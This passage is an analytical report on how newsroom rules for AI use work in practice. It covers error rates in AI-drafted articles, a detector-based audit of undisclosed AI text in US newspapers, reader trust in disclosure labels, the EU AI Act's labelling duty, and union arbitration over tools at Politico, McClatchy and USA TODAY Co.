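Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Edwards reported on AI for a living, and Deloitte's team had received training. According to the Irish Examiner's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist over AI-generated quotes in newsletter*, Vandermeersch admitted that he had failed to exercise the oversight he had urged on colleagues. These examples can't show that training is useless, because nobody knows how many errors other trained people caught.

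From November 2022, the American technology site CNET published 77 short explainers on personal finance that an AI tool had drafted. Editors wrote the outlines, then reviewed, expanded and edited the drafts. After outsiders found mistakes in one article, CNET checked all 77 and corrected 41 (53%).

CNET's corrections are a poor result for human review, but the company described only a small number of them as substantial. Others dealt with transposed figures, incomplete company names or vague language. CNET gave no comparable figure for articles written without AI, and the tool is now four years old. Small errors still get past editors, though. CJR reports that AI-assisted evening roundups at the Sacramento Bee have mixed up the days of the week.

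The CNET figure also doesn't show what share of errors the editors caught, because nobody counted the errors in the drafts. If e is the share of drafts with an error and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, then the share of published texts with an error is

e × (1 − d)

A more accurate AI tool could leave readers with more errors if it makes reviewers careless enough. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of these errors, so 2% of published texts are wrong. If a better tool cuts the error rate in drafts to 5%, but reviewers relax because they rarely find anything and catch only half, then 2.5% of published texts are wrong.

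Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person checks the work. Two people who each independently catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%. If the second assumes the first has compared the quotations with the source, the figure stays close to 80%. An editor who receives a clean draft from an experienced reporter has good reason to make that assumption, especially if nobody has mentioned that AI was involved.

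We can't tell from these cases how many errors editors catch, but a newsroom could measure this by planting known errors in AI summaries, such as an altered quotation or an invented professor. To test whether instructions work, it could randomly give some editors a general reminder to check the output and ask others to note where in the source they found each quotation. The written note should work better, because an editor can't fill it in without opening the source. It would also take longer, so the newsroom should record the time spent too.

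### Why the cases give no failure rate

Tobitt's list covers the main cases in which AI use in journalism has gone wrong, so it leaves out articles in which a reporter checked an AI summary properly, or didn't check it but the summary happened to be accurate. Most journalists now use AI, so the articles on the list could be a tiny share of all those produced with it.

The list also misses errors that nobody has noticed. Outsiders such as the Times reader, the journalist at Information and the Australian academic found several of the errors described above because they knew the source or looked for it. A false quotation from an obscure report, attributed to somebody who doesn't read the newspaper, could stay online for years.

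The explanations also come mostly from the organisations involved, which have an interest in blaming an individual's lapse rather than a faulty rule or an impossible workload. They may be right, but an outside reader can't easily tell.

A few outlets rechecked other work. Ars Technica reviewed its recent articles and found no further problems. Berlingske hired an outside consultant to examine everything else its journalist had published since the start of the year. The consultant found no more errors from breaches of the AI code, but found small errors in four articles that had nothing to do with AI. A fair comparison therefore also needs the error rate of work done without AI.

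The figures for Van den Bos (15 of 53 posts) and CNET (41 of 77 articles) each cover one writer or one tool already under suspicion. To estimate a general rate, a newsroom would have to check a random sample of its AI-assisted articles against their sources, including articles that had drawn no complaints. It would first need to know which articles involved AI, which is easier for an outlet that keeps an internal register, as the Financial Times does.

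## Rules that require disclosure

A newsroom can recheck its AI-assisted articles only if it knows which ones they are, and often only the person who used the tool can identify them. Disclosure rules require that person to tell an editor, the readers or both. In the 2023 sample, 47 of 52 newsroom codes had such a rule, slightly more than the number that required human review.

Disclosure to readers is easier to study than the other common rules because anyone can look for a label on a published article, while outsiders can't see a reporter paste notes into a chatbot or skip a check. It is harder to work out which unlabelled articles should have had a label.

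### AI text in American newspapers

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Jenna Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper about twice a week and ran them all through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram scores a text segment by segment, then labels the whole as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

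In the final version of the study (2026), Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles (17,059), labelling 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. Weather stories had the highest rate of any topic, at 27.7%, compared with 4.3% for stories about war and conflict.

Pangram flagged AI text in 1.7% of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3% at smaller ones. A minority of small papers with very high rates pull up the average for the smaller group. The median small paper had 2.9% of its articles flagged and the median large one 1.8%, and one of the two statistical tests that compared papers rather than articles found no significant difference. The comparison covers only about half of the articles, because the researchers had no circulation figures for the rest, and only 24 papers counted as large.

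Ownership seems to matter too. The newspaper chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%.

Russell and colleagues also examined opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Between June and September 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% of these, compared with 0.71% of the same papers' news articles. Most of the 219 opinion writers with at least one flagged piece since 2022 were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives. Well-known staff columnists had rates close to zero.

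Readers have a practical reason to want to know about AI use. The researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written, and found false claims in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. One Kentucky paper, The Advocate-Messenger, reported in an article about its own history that it prints five days a week, when it prints two. Part of the gap may come from the papers rather than the software, since a small newsroom that relies on AI probably has fewer people to check articles, but the cause makes little difference to a reader deciding how far to believe an article.

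### How many of the flags are wrong

Pangram's maker has an interest in these results, because a study that finds a lot of undisclosed AI text is good advertising for a product that detects it. Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, a University of Maryland article partly based on a Pangram press release, lists four of the study's authors as working with the company, including its co-founder Bradley Emi.

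The detector's false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI, shows how much this could matter. The rate applies to the human-written articles, of which there were about 170,000, and not to the 17,059 flagged ones. If N is the number of articles, F the number flagged and f the false positive rate, and if the detector catches all the AI text, then

false flags = f × (N − F) / (1 − f)

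If the detector misses some AI text, fewer of the articles are human-written and the number of false flags is slightly lower.

| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Pangram's own figure for news articles | About 2 | 0.01% |
| 0.08% | A separate test by Jabarian and Imas in 2025 | About 140 | 0.8% |
| 0.10% | The researchers' test on opinion pieces from before ChatGPT | About 170 | 1% |
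| 1% | A pessimistic assumption | About 1,700 | 10% |

The separate test found a false-positive rate 80 times as high as the company's, which is a good reason not to rely on a maker's own figure. But even if Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, the share of articles with AI text would fall only from 9.1% to 8.2%. And 1% is too high, at least for the large papers, because Pangram flagged only 0.71% of news articles at the three national dailies, including any it flagged correctly.

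Pangram might still wrongly flag articles in small local papers, since they can be formulaic. Russell and colleagues found some evidence against this in about 20,000 articles by ten reporters who had several flagged articles in 2025 and had also published before ChatGPT. If the reporters' own style had triggered the flags, Pangram should have flagged their older work too. It flagged almost none of their articles from before ChatGPT, but 15.7% of those from 2023 and 40.4% of those from 2025.

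A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram less often than one would expect from these figures. It found no AI in 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, and found some in 10 of 500 that Pangram had labelled human-written. The researchers attributed the disagreement about the AI-labelled articles to how each product treats mixed text. That isn't very convincing, because they had already counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI. GPTZero may just miss more AI text than Pangram does.

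GPTZero would flag nearly the same share of the whole collection as Pangram, about 9%, assuming it treats mixed articles like fully AI-generated ones. It would not flag about a fifth of the articles Pangram flagged, but it would flag about 3,400 that Pangram passed. The overall share is therefore fairly reliable, but a flag on any single article is much less so.

A detector's flags are least reliable at newspapers that hardly use AI. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles, two of them written with AI, and the false positive rate is 0.10%. The detector will flag about three articles, one of them wrongly. An editor who disciplined all three writers would punish an innocent one. Russell and colleagues warn readers not to treat a flag as proof of who wrote an article.

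A correct flag also doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. In a mixed article, AI may have written half the text or only polished a reporter's draft, and the detector can't distinguish between the two. Many codes would require a label only in the first case.

### Seven disclosures in 200 articles

The researchers checked flagged articles from different newspapers for a disclosure of AI use, and looked for a policy on each newspaper's website. In the final version of the study, seven of the 200 articles disclosed AI use. In the first version, five of 100 did, and the abstract in the conference proceedings still gives that earlier figure.

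| | First sample | Final sample |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, each from a different paper | 100 | 200 |
| Papers with no public policy on AI | 91 | 186 |
| Papers that allow AI with conditions | 7 | 12 |
| Papers that ban AI | 2 | 2 |
| Articles that disclosed AI use | 5 | 7 |

In the first sample, five of the seven papers whose policies required disclosure complied, and none of the other 93 disclosed anything. If the five disclosures had been distributed at random among the 100 articles, the chance of all five being at those seven papers would have been about one in 3.6 million. Compliance was lower in the final sample, at seven in 12 even if all the disclosures came from the 12 papers that allow AI.

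This pattern may not mean that a written rule makes people disclose, because the few disclosures were all on weather forecasts, air quality alerts and similar reports. Advance Publications, which owns PennLive and Oregon Live, uses AI for most of its weather stories, and Pangram flagged 81% of them. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated* that a PennLive weather story ended with the sentence "Generative AI was used to produce an initial draft of this story", followed by a note that staff had reviewed it. Somebody probably wrote that sentence once and attached it to every weather report, so no reporter had to decide each time whether to admit to using AI.

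The company's choice to automate weather reports openly could then explain both the policy and the label, since publishers that are comfortable with AI may adopt both while others adopt neither. Some of the five papers may also share an owner, in which case they did not all decide independently. The sample is also very small. With five of seven papers complying, the true rate among papers with such rules could plausibly be anywhere between about 29% and 96%.

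The sample also gives each newspaper equal weight, however many AI articles it publishes. A chain that labels hundreds of weather reports counts no more than a paper with one unlabelled feature, so the share of all AI articles with a label could be higher than 3.5%.

A better test would be whether PennLive reporters also disclose AI use in political stories, where no template does it for them. If they do, the policy is probably having some effect. Comparing the same newspaper before and after it adopted a rule would also help. The researchers plan to add new articles and new disclosure checks to their data, which could make that possible.

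The two papers with bans, the New York Post and the student-run Michigan Daily, each had a flagged article in the sample. Under the Daily's policy, staff who produce content with generative AI can lose their jobs. Flags are most likely to be false at papers like these. If the flags are right, though, the writers had a reason not to disclose their AI use, because doing so would have meant admitting they broke the rules.

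### Why staff don't disclose

None of the ten reporters with a history of flagged articles told readers about using AI. The researchers emailed those whose addresses they could find and got no replies, so the reasons for not disclosing it have to be inferred from the rules and from experiments on readers.

Vague thresholds are one likely reason. The policy that the researchers quote as typical of newspapers allowing AI requires journalists to disclose when "AI-assisted content" is approved for publication. Read literally, this covers using AI to transcribe an interview, tighten three paragraphs or suggest a headline. Few reporters would read it that way. If they did, nearly every article would need a label, since most journalists now use AI, and the labels would not help readers judge which articles to be careful with.

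Newsrooms sometimes publish AI-generated text without knowing it. Russell and colleagues found an article in the Calexico Chronicle that Pangram classified as human-written except for one quotation, which the person quoted had apparently produced with AI. Pangram also flagged many obituaries, possibly because families had used a chatbot to write them. Editors can't disclose AI use they don't know about, which is an argument for asking contributors as well as staff whether they used it.

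Disclosure can also reduce readers' trust. In Pew Research Center surveys that the audit cites, 76% of Americans thought it highly important to know whether AI had generated what they were reading, but 56% said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew that AI had written it.

Surveys only record how people expect to react. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested the reactions of 40 participants directly. They read political and lifestyle news with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. AI had played a small part in some articles and a large part in others. Prajod measured trust with a standard questionnaire and recorded whether participants checked the sources and whether they chose to subscribe.

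Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed disclosure. Source-checking rose with both kinds, and more with the detailed one.

The experiment had only 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a fall in trust after a one-line label. Even if every participant saw every version, it would miss a fall of 0.3 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary) about half the time, and a fall of that size would matter to a newspaper with a million readers. The evidence that the detailed disclosure lowered trust is stronger, because that fall was large enough to detect in a small group.

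*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) describes an experiment with 34 participants that had the same result. Readers who saw a detailed disclosure, covering matters such as human oversight, editorial accountability and how to report an error, trusted the news less than readers who saw a one-line disclosure. The two experiments are so similar that it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence.

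The one-line label also has a drawback, because it tells readers that AI was involved but not how, so they may search the text for signs of it. Participants did value some of the details separately, such as knowing that a person had been involved. PennLive's sentence is a sensible compromise because it gives the tool's role and the human check in a couple of dozen words, but neither experiment shows how readers would respond to it.

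The paper also warns that detailed disclosures could turn into "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people. Readers might see a block of text about AI, assume the outlet is honest and scroll past, so the disclosure would earn their trust without informing them.

Lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result. If 41% of AI-generated articles contain false claims, it is sensible for readers to be more wary and check the sources. But their wariness hurts the newspaper that labels its AI use, not a competitor that uses AI without a label. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a label drives away one subscriber in 100, while being caught hiding AI use would drive away 20 in 100. A newspaper would then expect to lose fewer subscribers by staying silent as long as its chance of being caught is below 5%. With only seven disclosures in 200 articles, many publishers may have made roughly this calculation,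 or, more likely, never thought about it.

The first newspaper to label all its AI use is at a disadvantage while the others wait, and a code alone can do little about that. A legal duty on all publishers could remove the disadvantage.

### The European duty to label AI text

The European Union now has such a duty, in Article 50 of its AI Act. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and text published before then needs no label, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Only companies whose AI systems were already on the market got a grace period, now ended, which gave them until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. National regulators do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, though regulators can take a small company's size into account.

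The duty to label text falls on "deployers", meaning organisations or people who use AI professionally. A newspaper is the deployer when a reporter uses a tool on its behalf, or when a freelancer does so under its responsibility and control. A guest columnist who drafts an essay with a private chatbot account is a harder case, because the newspaper didn't control the tool.

Deployers must label AI-generated or AI-altered text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, health, consumer safety and economic or cultural developments that people might debate. This covers most newspaper content and much of what governments publish.

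There is a large exception, however. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July, reviewers must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. An editor must have the authority to change or reject the text, and must use it in practice. Spelling corrections, quick approvals, automated checks and "the mere existence of an editorial policy" are not enough.

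The table applies the guidelines to some typical cases, nearly all of them the Commission's own examples.

| Text | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council decision, with no review | Yes |
| AI summary of an article, under the control of the editor-in-chief | No |
| AI translation of a human-written article, after a person has reviewed it | No |
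| AI articles that another AI system edited and a person checked only for grammar | Yes |
| Article that AI substantially reworded after the editor had approved it | Yes, unless someone reviews it again |
| Weather institute's AI storm warning on social media, with no review | Yes |
| Public safety warning written by AI and approved by an official | No |
| Chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see | No, because it isn't published |

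Under the law, then, human review removes the duty to disclose, so a newspaper could have AI write every article without telling its readers, provided that somebody properly checked each one. The Australian Finance Department has a similar rule, which ties disclosure partly to whether an expert has reviewed the text. The law requires less disclosure than most newsroom codes, so a European publisher that wants to be open about AI use still needs its own rule.

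The exception makes some sense. Readers mostly care whether an article is accurate and whether somebody answers for it, and a publisher that wants to avoid labels has a reason to check its articles properly. But publishers judge their own checks and have an incentive to find them good enough. Berlingske had an editor-in-chief and a clear AI code when it published an article with invented experts in May 2026, before the law applied. By the Commission's standard the article would probably have needed a label, since nobody had compared it with its source, but a newsroom that knew the facts were unchecked would have fixed the article instead of labelling it.

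More newsrooms may accidentally break the rule on late changes, because publishing software can produce headlines, summaries and shorter versions after an editor has approved the article. If AI substantially changes the text at that stage, the earlier review no longer counts.

The rule is stricter for pictures, sound and video. Deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or altered material that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic, need a label even if an editor has approved them. The duty is lighter for satire and art, but not for news. Colour correction normally doesn't need a label. An EU newspaper would probably have to label a photograph in which AI had changed two politicians' faces, as happened at the Norwegian paper Smaalenenes Avis.

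Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) calls the threshold for editorial control vague. Krisztina Rozgonyi, a media policy researcher interviewed for the report, thinks ordinary professional editing meets it, but each individual's responsibilities have to be clear. She suggests that small outlets may now have to write down their editorial policies. The law could therefore lead to more codes, though the Commission has made clear that having a code doesn't prove anything about what staff do.

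Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice on labelling, which the Commission has approved. It is an agreement with regulators, not an AI code for staff. Publishers that don't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

Regulators will have trouble finding breaches, because a detector can suggest that AI wrote an article but can't show whether an editor checked the facts. An unlabelled AI article may be legal if an editor did, so an authority would have to ask the publisher who reviewed the text and what they did. A newsroom could answer if its editors note where they found each quotation, but one whose code only promises "human oversight" would have to rely on people's memories.

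## How codes are enforced

To enforce an AI code, somebody has to notice a breach and have the power to act on it. Only four of the 52 newsroom codes from 2023 mention any means of enforcement, so editors mostly use their ordinary powers to correct, remove, suspend and dismiss. Unions, auditors, privacy regulators and courts can also enforce some rules, and software can help to find breaches. An editor can punish a reporter for breaking the code, but a reporter who thinks the publisher has broken it often has nobody to complain to.

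### Discipline by editors

The table lists nine breaches of written AI rules at news organisations in 2026. Most of the details come from Tobitt's running list for Press Gazette. It excludes cases where the outlet said nobody had broken a rule, or had no rule against what the writer did.

| Outlet and writer | Rule | Who noticed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, August: Ricardo Hausmann, guest columnist | No AI in writing articles, apart from approved exceptions | Not stated | Note at the top of the column |
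| Sydney Morning Herald, June: Cath Ellis, guest writer | No stories written with AI | Not stated | Article removed |
| Berlingske, May: staff journalist | No AI-written articles; a journalist must process AI output | Journalist at another newspaper | Suspension, then return to work |
| New York Times, April: Canada bureau chief | Check what AI tools return | Reader | Correction; no penalty announced |
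| New York Times, March: Alex Preston, freelance reviewer | No reliance on AI or unattributed copying | Reader | End of the relationship |
| Mediahuis, March: Peter Vandermeersch, fellow and former head of the Irish business | Human oversight and transparency | NRC, a newspaper in the same group | Suspension from the fellowship |
| Crikey, March: Jo Tarnawsky, contributor | No AI | Professor of AI, on LinkedIn | Four articles removed |
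| The Saturday Paper, article from February: Jo Tarnawsky, contributor | No AI in producing journalism | Not stated | Note at the end of the article |
| Ars Technica, February: Benj Edwards, staff reporter | No AI-generated material unless labelled as a demonstration | Not stated | Dismissal |

Outsiders found four of the five breaches whose discovery is on record, and in the fifth NRC exposed its own former editor. Tobitt doesn't say how four further breaches came to light. The Financial Times's note opens with "It has come to our attention", which suggests that somebody told the paper.

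The list probably overstates how often outsiders catch breaches, because Press Gazette usually doesn't hear about AI text that an editor rejects in a draft. But once a breach is in print, its discovery can depend on luck. Preston would probably still be reviewing for the Times if the AI tool had taken material from an obscure blog instead of The Guardian.

The penalties follow no obvious scale. Ars Technica and The New York Times both published an AI paraphrase as a quotation. Ars Technica dismissed Edwards, while the Times has announced no penalty for its bureau chief. The Times may have acted privately, since employers seldom publish disciplinary decisions, but staff at either outlet would struggle to predict the penalty for a breach from the written rule.

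Any penalty fell on the writer, and Tobitt mentions no penalty for an editor who approved one of these texts. Editors can reasonably say they didn't know the writer had used AI, but the writer was also the one penalised when the publisher's own process failed. After the Chicago Sun-Times printed its reading list of invented books, the supplier, King Features, cited its strict policy against AI-created content and, Tobitt reports, dropped the freelancer who had made the list. The newspaper, which hadn't read the list, changed its rules.

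### Guest columns at two financial newspapers

In August 2026 the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal both learned that a prominent guest had used AI to write an opinion piece. Hausmann, a Harvard economist, had used it to condense a longer draft about Donald Trump's tariffs. The Financial Times told readers in a note that its code "specifically prohibits the use of AI in the writing process", but left the column online. It added that Hausmann had used AI before he submitted the piece and before the paper edited it, a detail that both informs readers and protects the newspaper.

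Less than two weeks later, the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller told the news site NOTUS "of course I used AI" for a Journal article criticising the US Treasury's plan to buy back bonds. He compared it to using a calculator, though he denied that AI had written the whole piece and said he had rejected some of its suggestions. Paul Gigot, the Journal's opinion editor, defended him, arguing that the paper should ask whether the piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it.

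Druckenmiller seems to have used AI more heavily than Hausmann, since the detector Pangram labelled his article 100% AI and Hausmann's 79%. Only Hausmann's piece carries a mark, because the Financial Times has a rule that covers contributors and the Journal has published none. In its public statement on AI, the Journal covers its own journalism and promises that a journalist reviews work with AI inputs before publication.

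There is a good argument for Gigot's position. People read an opinion piece by a famous investor to find out what the investor thinks, and press officers and speechwriters drafted such pieces long before chatbots existed. If the opinion is really Druckenmiller's, the reader has lost little.

The test is hard to apply to writers the editor doesn't know. Gigot relied on the Journal's long relationship with Druckenmiller, which an unknown writer with the same draft wouldn't have. Relationships can also mislead editors. In October, OpenAI revealed that an Iranian operation had used ChatGPT and placed almost 100 articles in news outlets under seven fake bylines. Tobitt reports that the publisher of one Florida weekly, the Port St Joe Star, didn't verify the author because the column came from a think tank that regularly sent him material.

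The Sydney Morning Herald was stricter than either paper. It took down an article by Ellis, who studies academic integrity at Western Sydney University. She had loaded 40,000 words of her own writing into Microsoft's Copilot and built the early drafts from its summaries. Ellis said that the piece was written "with" AI but not "by" AI, and her university called her use of AI "sophisticated and appropriate". The Herald's executive editor, Luke McIlveen, said that contributors couldn't use AI to write stories for publication.

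Ellis answered to two organisations with opposite views of the same act. Most outside contributors are in this position, since they bring habits from a workplace where AI may be normal or even encouraged. Hausmann and Druckenmiller don't work in newsrooms either. A newspaper that wants its own rule to apply to outside contributors has to tell them what the rule is.

### A rule that the contributor never received

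Crikey, an Australian news site, failed to do that. In March it published an article about "using ethical influence to create change" by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of it. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to check the sense and spelling, proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes improve a phrase.

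Crikey's guidelines prohibit AI, so the editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, removed Tarnawsky's article and three earlier ones in the series. Black admitted that Crikey hadn't sent Tarnawsky a link to the guidelines before she submitted the piece. She said the site needed to give new contributors clearer guidance, including on limited uses of AI, and find better ways to catch problems before publication.

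The removal may still have been right, because readers had been promised journalism without AI and the articles didn't meet that standard. But it is hard to defend as discipline, because a rule can't influence somebody who has never seen it, and Tarnawsky describes doing things that many people now do without thinking of them as AI writing. Marie Claire Australia's publisher, for example, lets reporters refine their wording with AI. The Saturday Paper, which doesn't allow AI in its journalism either, kept an article by Tarnawsky online with a note saying that she had made limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus.

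Crikey could easily have included a link to its AI policy in the commissioning email. Some editors have gone much further, mostly because some writers turned out not to exist. The Ottawa Citizen now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photo. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, says it won't publish articles whose authors fail to disclose AI use. These checks happen before publication, when an editor can refuse an article without harming anyone's reputation.

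### How a collective agreement changes who decides

A collective agreement is a contract between an employer and a union. If the union believes the employer has broken it, the union files a grievance, a formal complaint. If the two sides can't settle the grievance, an outside arbitrator, who acts much like a private judge, hears the evidence and issues a binding decision called an award.

Arbitrators can overturn editors' disciplinary decisions. In August 2026 an arbitrator ruled that The Washington Post had lacked sufficient cause to dismiss the columnist Karen Attiah over social media posts, and ordered the paper to reinstate her (Williams, 2026). The case did not involve AI, but a staff reporter dismissed over AI use could make the same argument if a union contract required sufficient cause. Hausmann, Preston and Tarnawsky were outside contributors and had no comparable protection from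 their publishers' decisions.

A contract can also impose duties on management, and the most important AI case so far was about those duties.

### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at Politico, an American politics news organisation, and E&E News, its energy and environment publication, belong to the PEN Guild, part of an American media union, the NewsGuild. Their first contract, ratified in 2024, has an article on AI. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

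Politico published live AI summaries of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and of the vice-presidential debate that autumn. In March 2025 it launched the Capitol AI Report Builder, which wrote policy reports for subscribers to Politico Pro, its service for policy professionals. The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) says that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and that the company removed errors without publishing its usual corrections. The Report Builder presented Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law and made up lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist.

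The union dates its first grievances to August 2024. These can only have concerned the convention summaries, because the debate took place in October and the Report Builder didn't exist for another seven months. Management and the union failed to settle the dispute, and the arbitrator heard it on 11 July 2025.

Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, testified for management. Asked whether he would publish some of the Report Builder's error-filled output as articles, he answered that the information "does not reflect reality, so in that sense, no". But he argued that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" and newsroom standards didn't apply, because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff didn't review its reports (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, citing Nieman Lab's account of the transcript).

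If the arbitrator had accepted this argument, a publisher could have exempted a product from its editorial rules, including the requirement for human review, by assigning it to engineers and leaving that review out.

On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled against Politico on both products. The NewsGuild says the arbitrator found that the company had given neither notice nor a chance to bargain. Politico had posted the live summaries in prime positions on its homepage, outside its normal publishing system and without human editing. The Report Builder had produced reports of about 500 words, with headlines and citations to Politico journalists' work, and no editor had reviewed them. According to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, the arbitrator called some of the output "erroneous and even absurd".

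The arbitrator reasoned that AI would easily outperform people if speed were the goal and accuracy could be sacrificed. But when accuracy and accountability are required, he wrote, AI "as used in these instances" couldn't yet match human work. That wording limits the ruling to what Politico did. It doesn't exclude a tool whose output an editor checks, and the contract never banned AI.

The two sides then negotiated a remedy for about six months. On 22 May 2026 the union announced that Politico had agreed to shut down the Report Builder and not to revive the live summaries (The NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, 2026). By then the Report Builder had apparently been available for 14 months, and 21 months had passed since the first grievances. Most of the detail about the award and settlement comes from the union, which won, but the quoted passages are the arbitrator's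 own.

### What the Politico clause had that a code lacks

Politico's promises about AI were in a union contract, so someone outside management decided what they meant, and Politico couldn't rewrite them without the union. If the same promises had been in an ordinary AI code, a reporter who objected to the Report Builder would have written to a senior editor, who would have replied that the tool sat outside the newsroom. Management would have judged its own product and found no breach. It could also have changed the wording the next day.

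The notice requirement was useful because it is easy to check whether a company told the union 60 days ahead. People can argue at length about whether an editor's glance at a summary counts as human oversight. Another clause required AI to follow Politico's existing ethical standards, which meant the union could enforce the company's own rules.

The clause gives the union notice and a right to bargain but no veto, so a company that waited 60 days and negotiated honestly could still launch a product that its journalists disliked. The oversight rule applies only to newsgathering, and management argued that the live summaries weren't newsgathering, according to TokenRing (2025), a syndicated article. The union calls the award a precedent, but another arbitrator reading a different contract can reach a different conclusion.

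Staff without a union can't use a union contract to enforce limits on AI. The newspaper group McClatchy uses a tool based on Anthropic's Claude, called the "content scaling agent", to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which isn't unionised, the repackaged articles carry the original reporter's name and a note that AI helped to produce them. At the Sacramento Bee, whose union won AI provisions in February, reporters withhold their names and an editor's name appears instead. According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), McClatchy executive Kathy Vetter said the company would use reporters' bylines on AI-generated content wherever a contract didn't prevent it.

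Two McClatchy newspapers use the same AI tool but label its output differently because of a contract. This is some of the clearest evidence that a written rule on AI affects what an employer publishes, although the employer had to negotiate this rule. Unions at several McClatchy papers have also filed grievances saying that the company introduced the tool without the advance notice their contracts require. McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026).

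### Why publishers prefer codes to contracts

The New York Times's editorial principles forbid generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. In contract talks, its union proposed a clause requiring human oversight of any AI use. CJR reports that management rejected or altered this and most of the union's other AI proposals at a session on 27 April 2026. The company publicly accepts the principle of human oversight but resists letting anyone else enforce it.

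Managers say they need flexibility because the technology keeps changing. Tyson Evans, chief product and brand officer of the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, said it was "too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up" and that a contract lasting several years was therefore a poor place for explicit guarantees. Staff there held a one-day strike in April, partly over AI. Evans's point has some merit, since codes that name particular tools and tasks go out of date quickly, and a publisher can't easily correct a contract mid-term.

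The argument is much weaker against a clause like Politico's, which requires 60 days' notice. That duty isn't tied to a specific technology, so it would also apply to tools that don't exist yet. A rule requiring human oversight is more likely to become outdated, because AI may become reliable enough for some routine texts to need less checking. The parties could agree to reopen such a rule after a year.

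Some publishers have offered or agreed to limits on AI use. The Times offered not to make digital replicas of reporters' images or voices without consent. The Seattle Times has agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories, though its union also wants protection for copy editors and photographers (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*). Staff at The Philadelphia Inquirer have approved a three-year contract with new rules on the newspaper's use of AI (Editor and Publisher, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*). But Lee Enterprises, which owns The Daily News in Longview, Washington, has refused to promise not to publish deepfakes, according to the union (The Daily Chronicle, *Longview NewsGuild*).

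The Times union also complained about the existing code in a letter to management, saying that staff must use AI "ethically" but get little guidance on what this means. A vague rule leaves managers plenty of room in their own decisions, but reporters find out what it means only when an editor decides they have broken it.

### The byline protest in Akron

On 28 October 2026, journalists at two Ohio newspapers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Kent Ravenna Record-Courier, began withholding their names from stories that featured a chatbot called DeeperDive. USA TODAY Co., which owns both papers, had recently added the chatbot to their websites, where it generates summaries of their coverage. The protest was due to last 14 days, a period that included the November elections.

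The journalists' union says that DeeperDive breaks the company's existing standards, which require a "human in the loop" before the company publishes computer-generated content. It wants the company to pause the tool and follow those standards. The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) gives the worst example, from October, when DeeperDive replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case.

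The company could argue that its rule covers articles but not a chatbot's answers to readers. The European Commission similarly says that a summary only one user can see doesn't count as published. But this distinction won't matter much to a reporter named as a murder suspect, and it would be a weak defence for summaries that every visitor to a story can see.

According to the union at the Akron Beacon Journal, the company published unchecked AI text. A reporter who did this would be breaking the same standard and could expect an editor to act, but staff could respond to the company only by removing their bylines and asking readers to sign a petition. Removing bylines embarrasses the publisher but doesn't stop it from using the chatbot. The Politico journalists could ask an arbitrator to find a breach because their contract included the duty of oversight.

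### Who checks a government department

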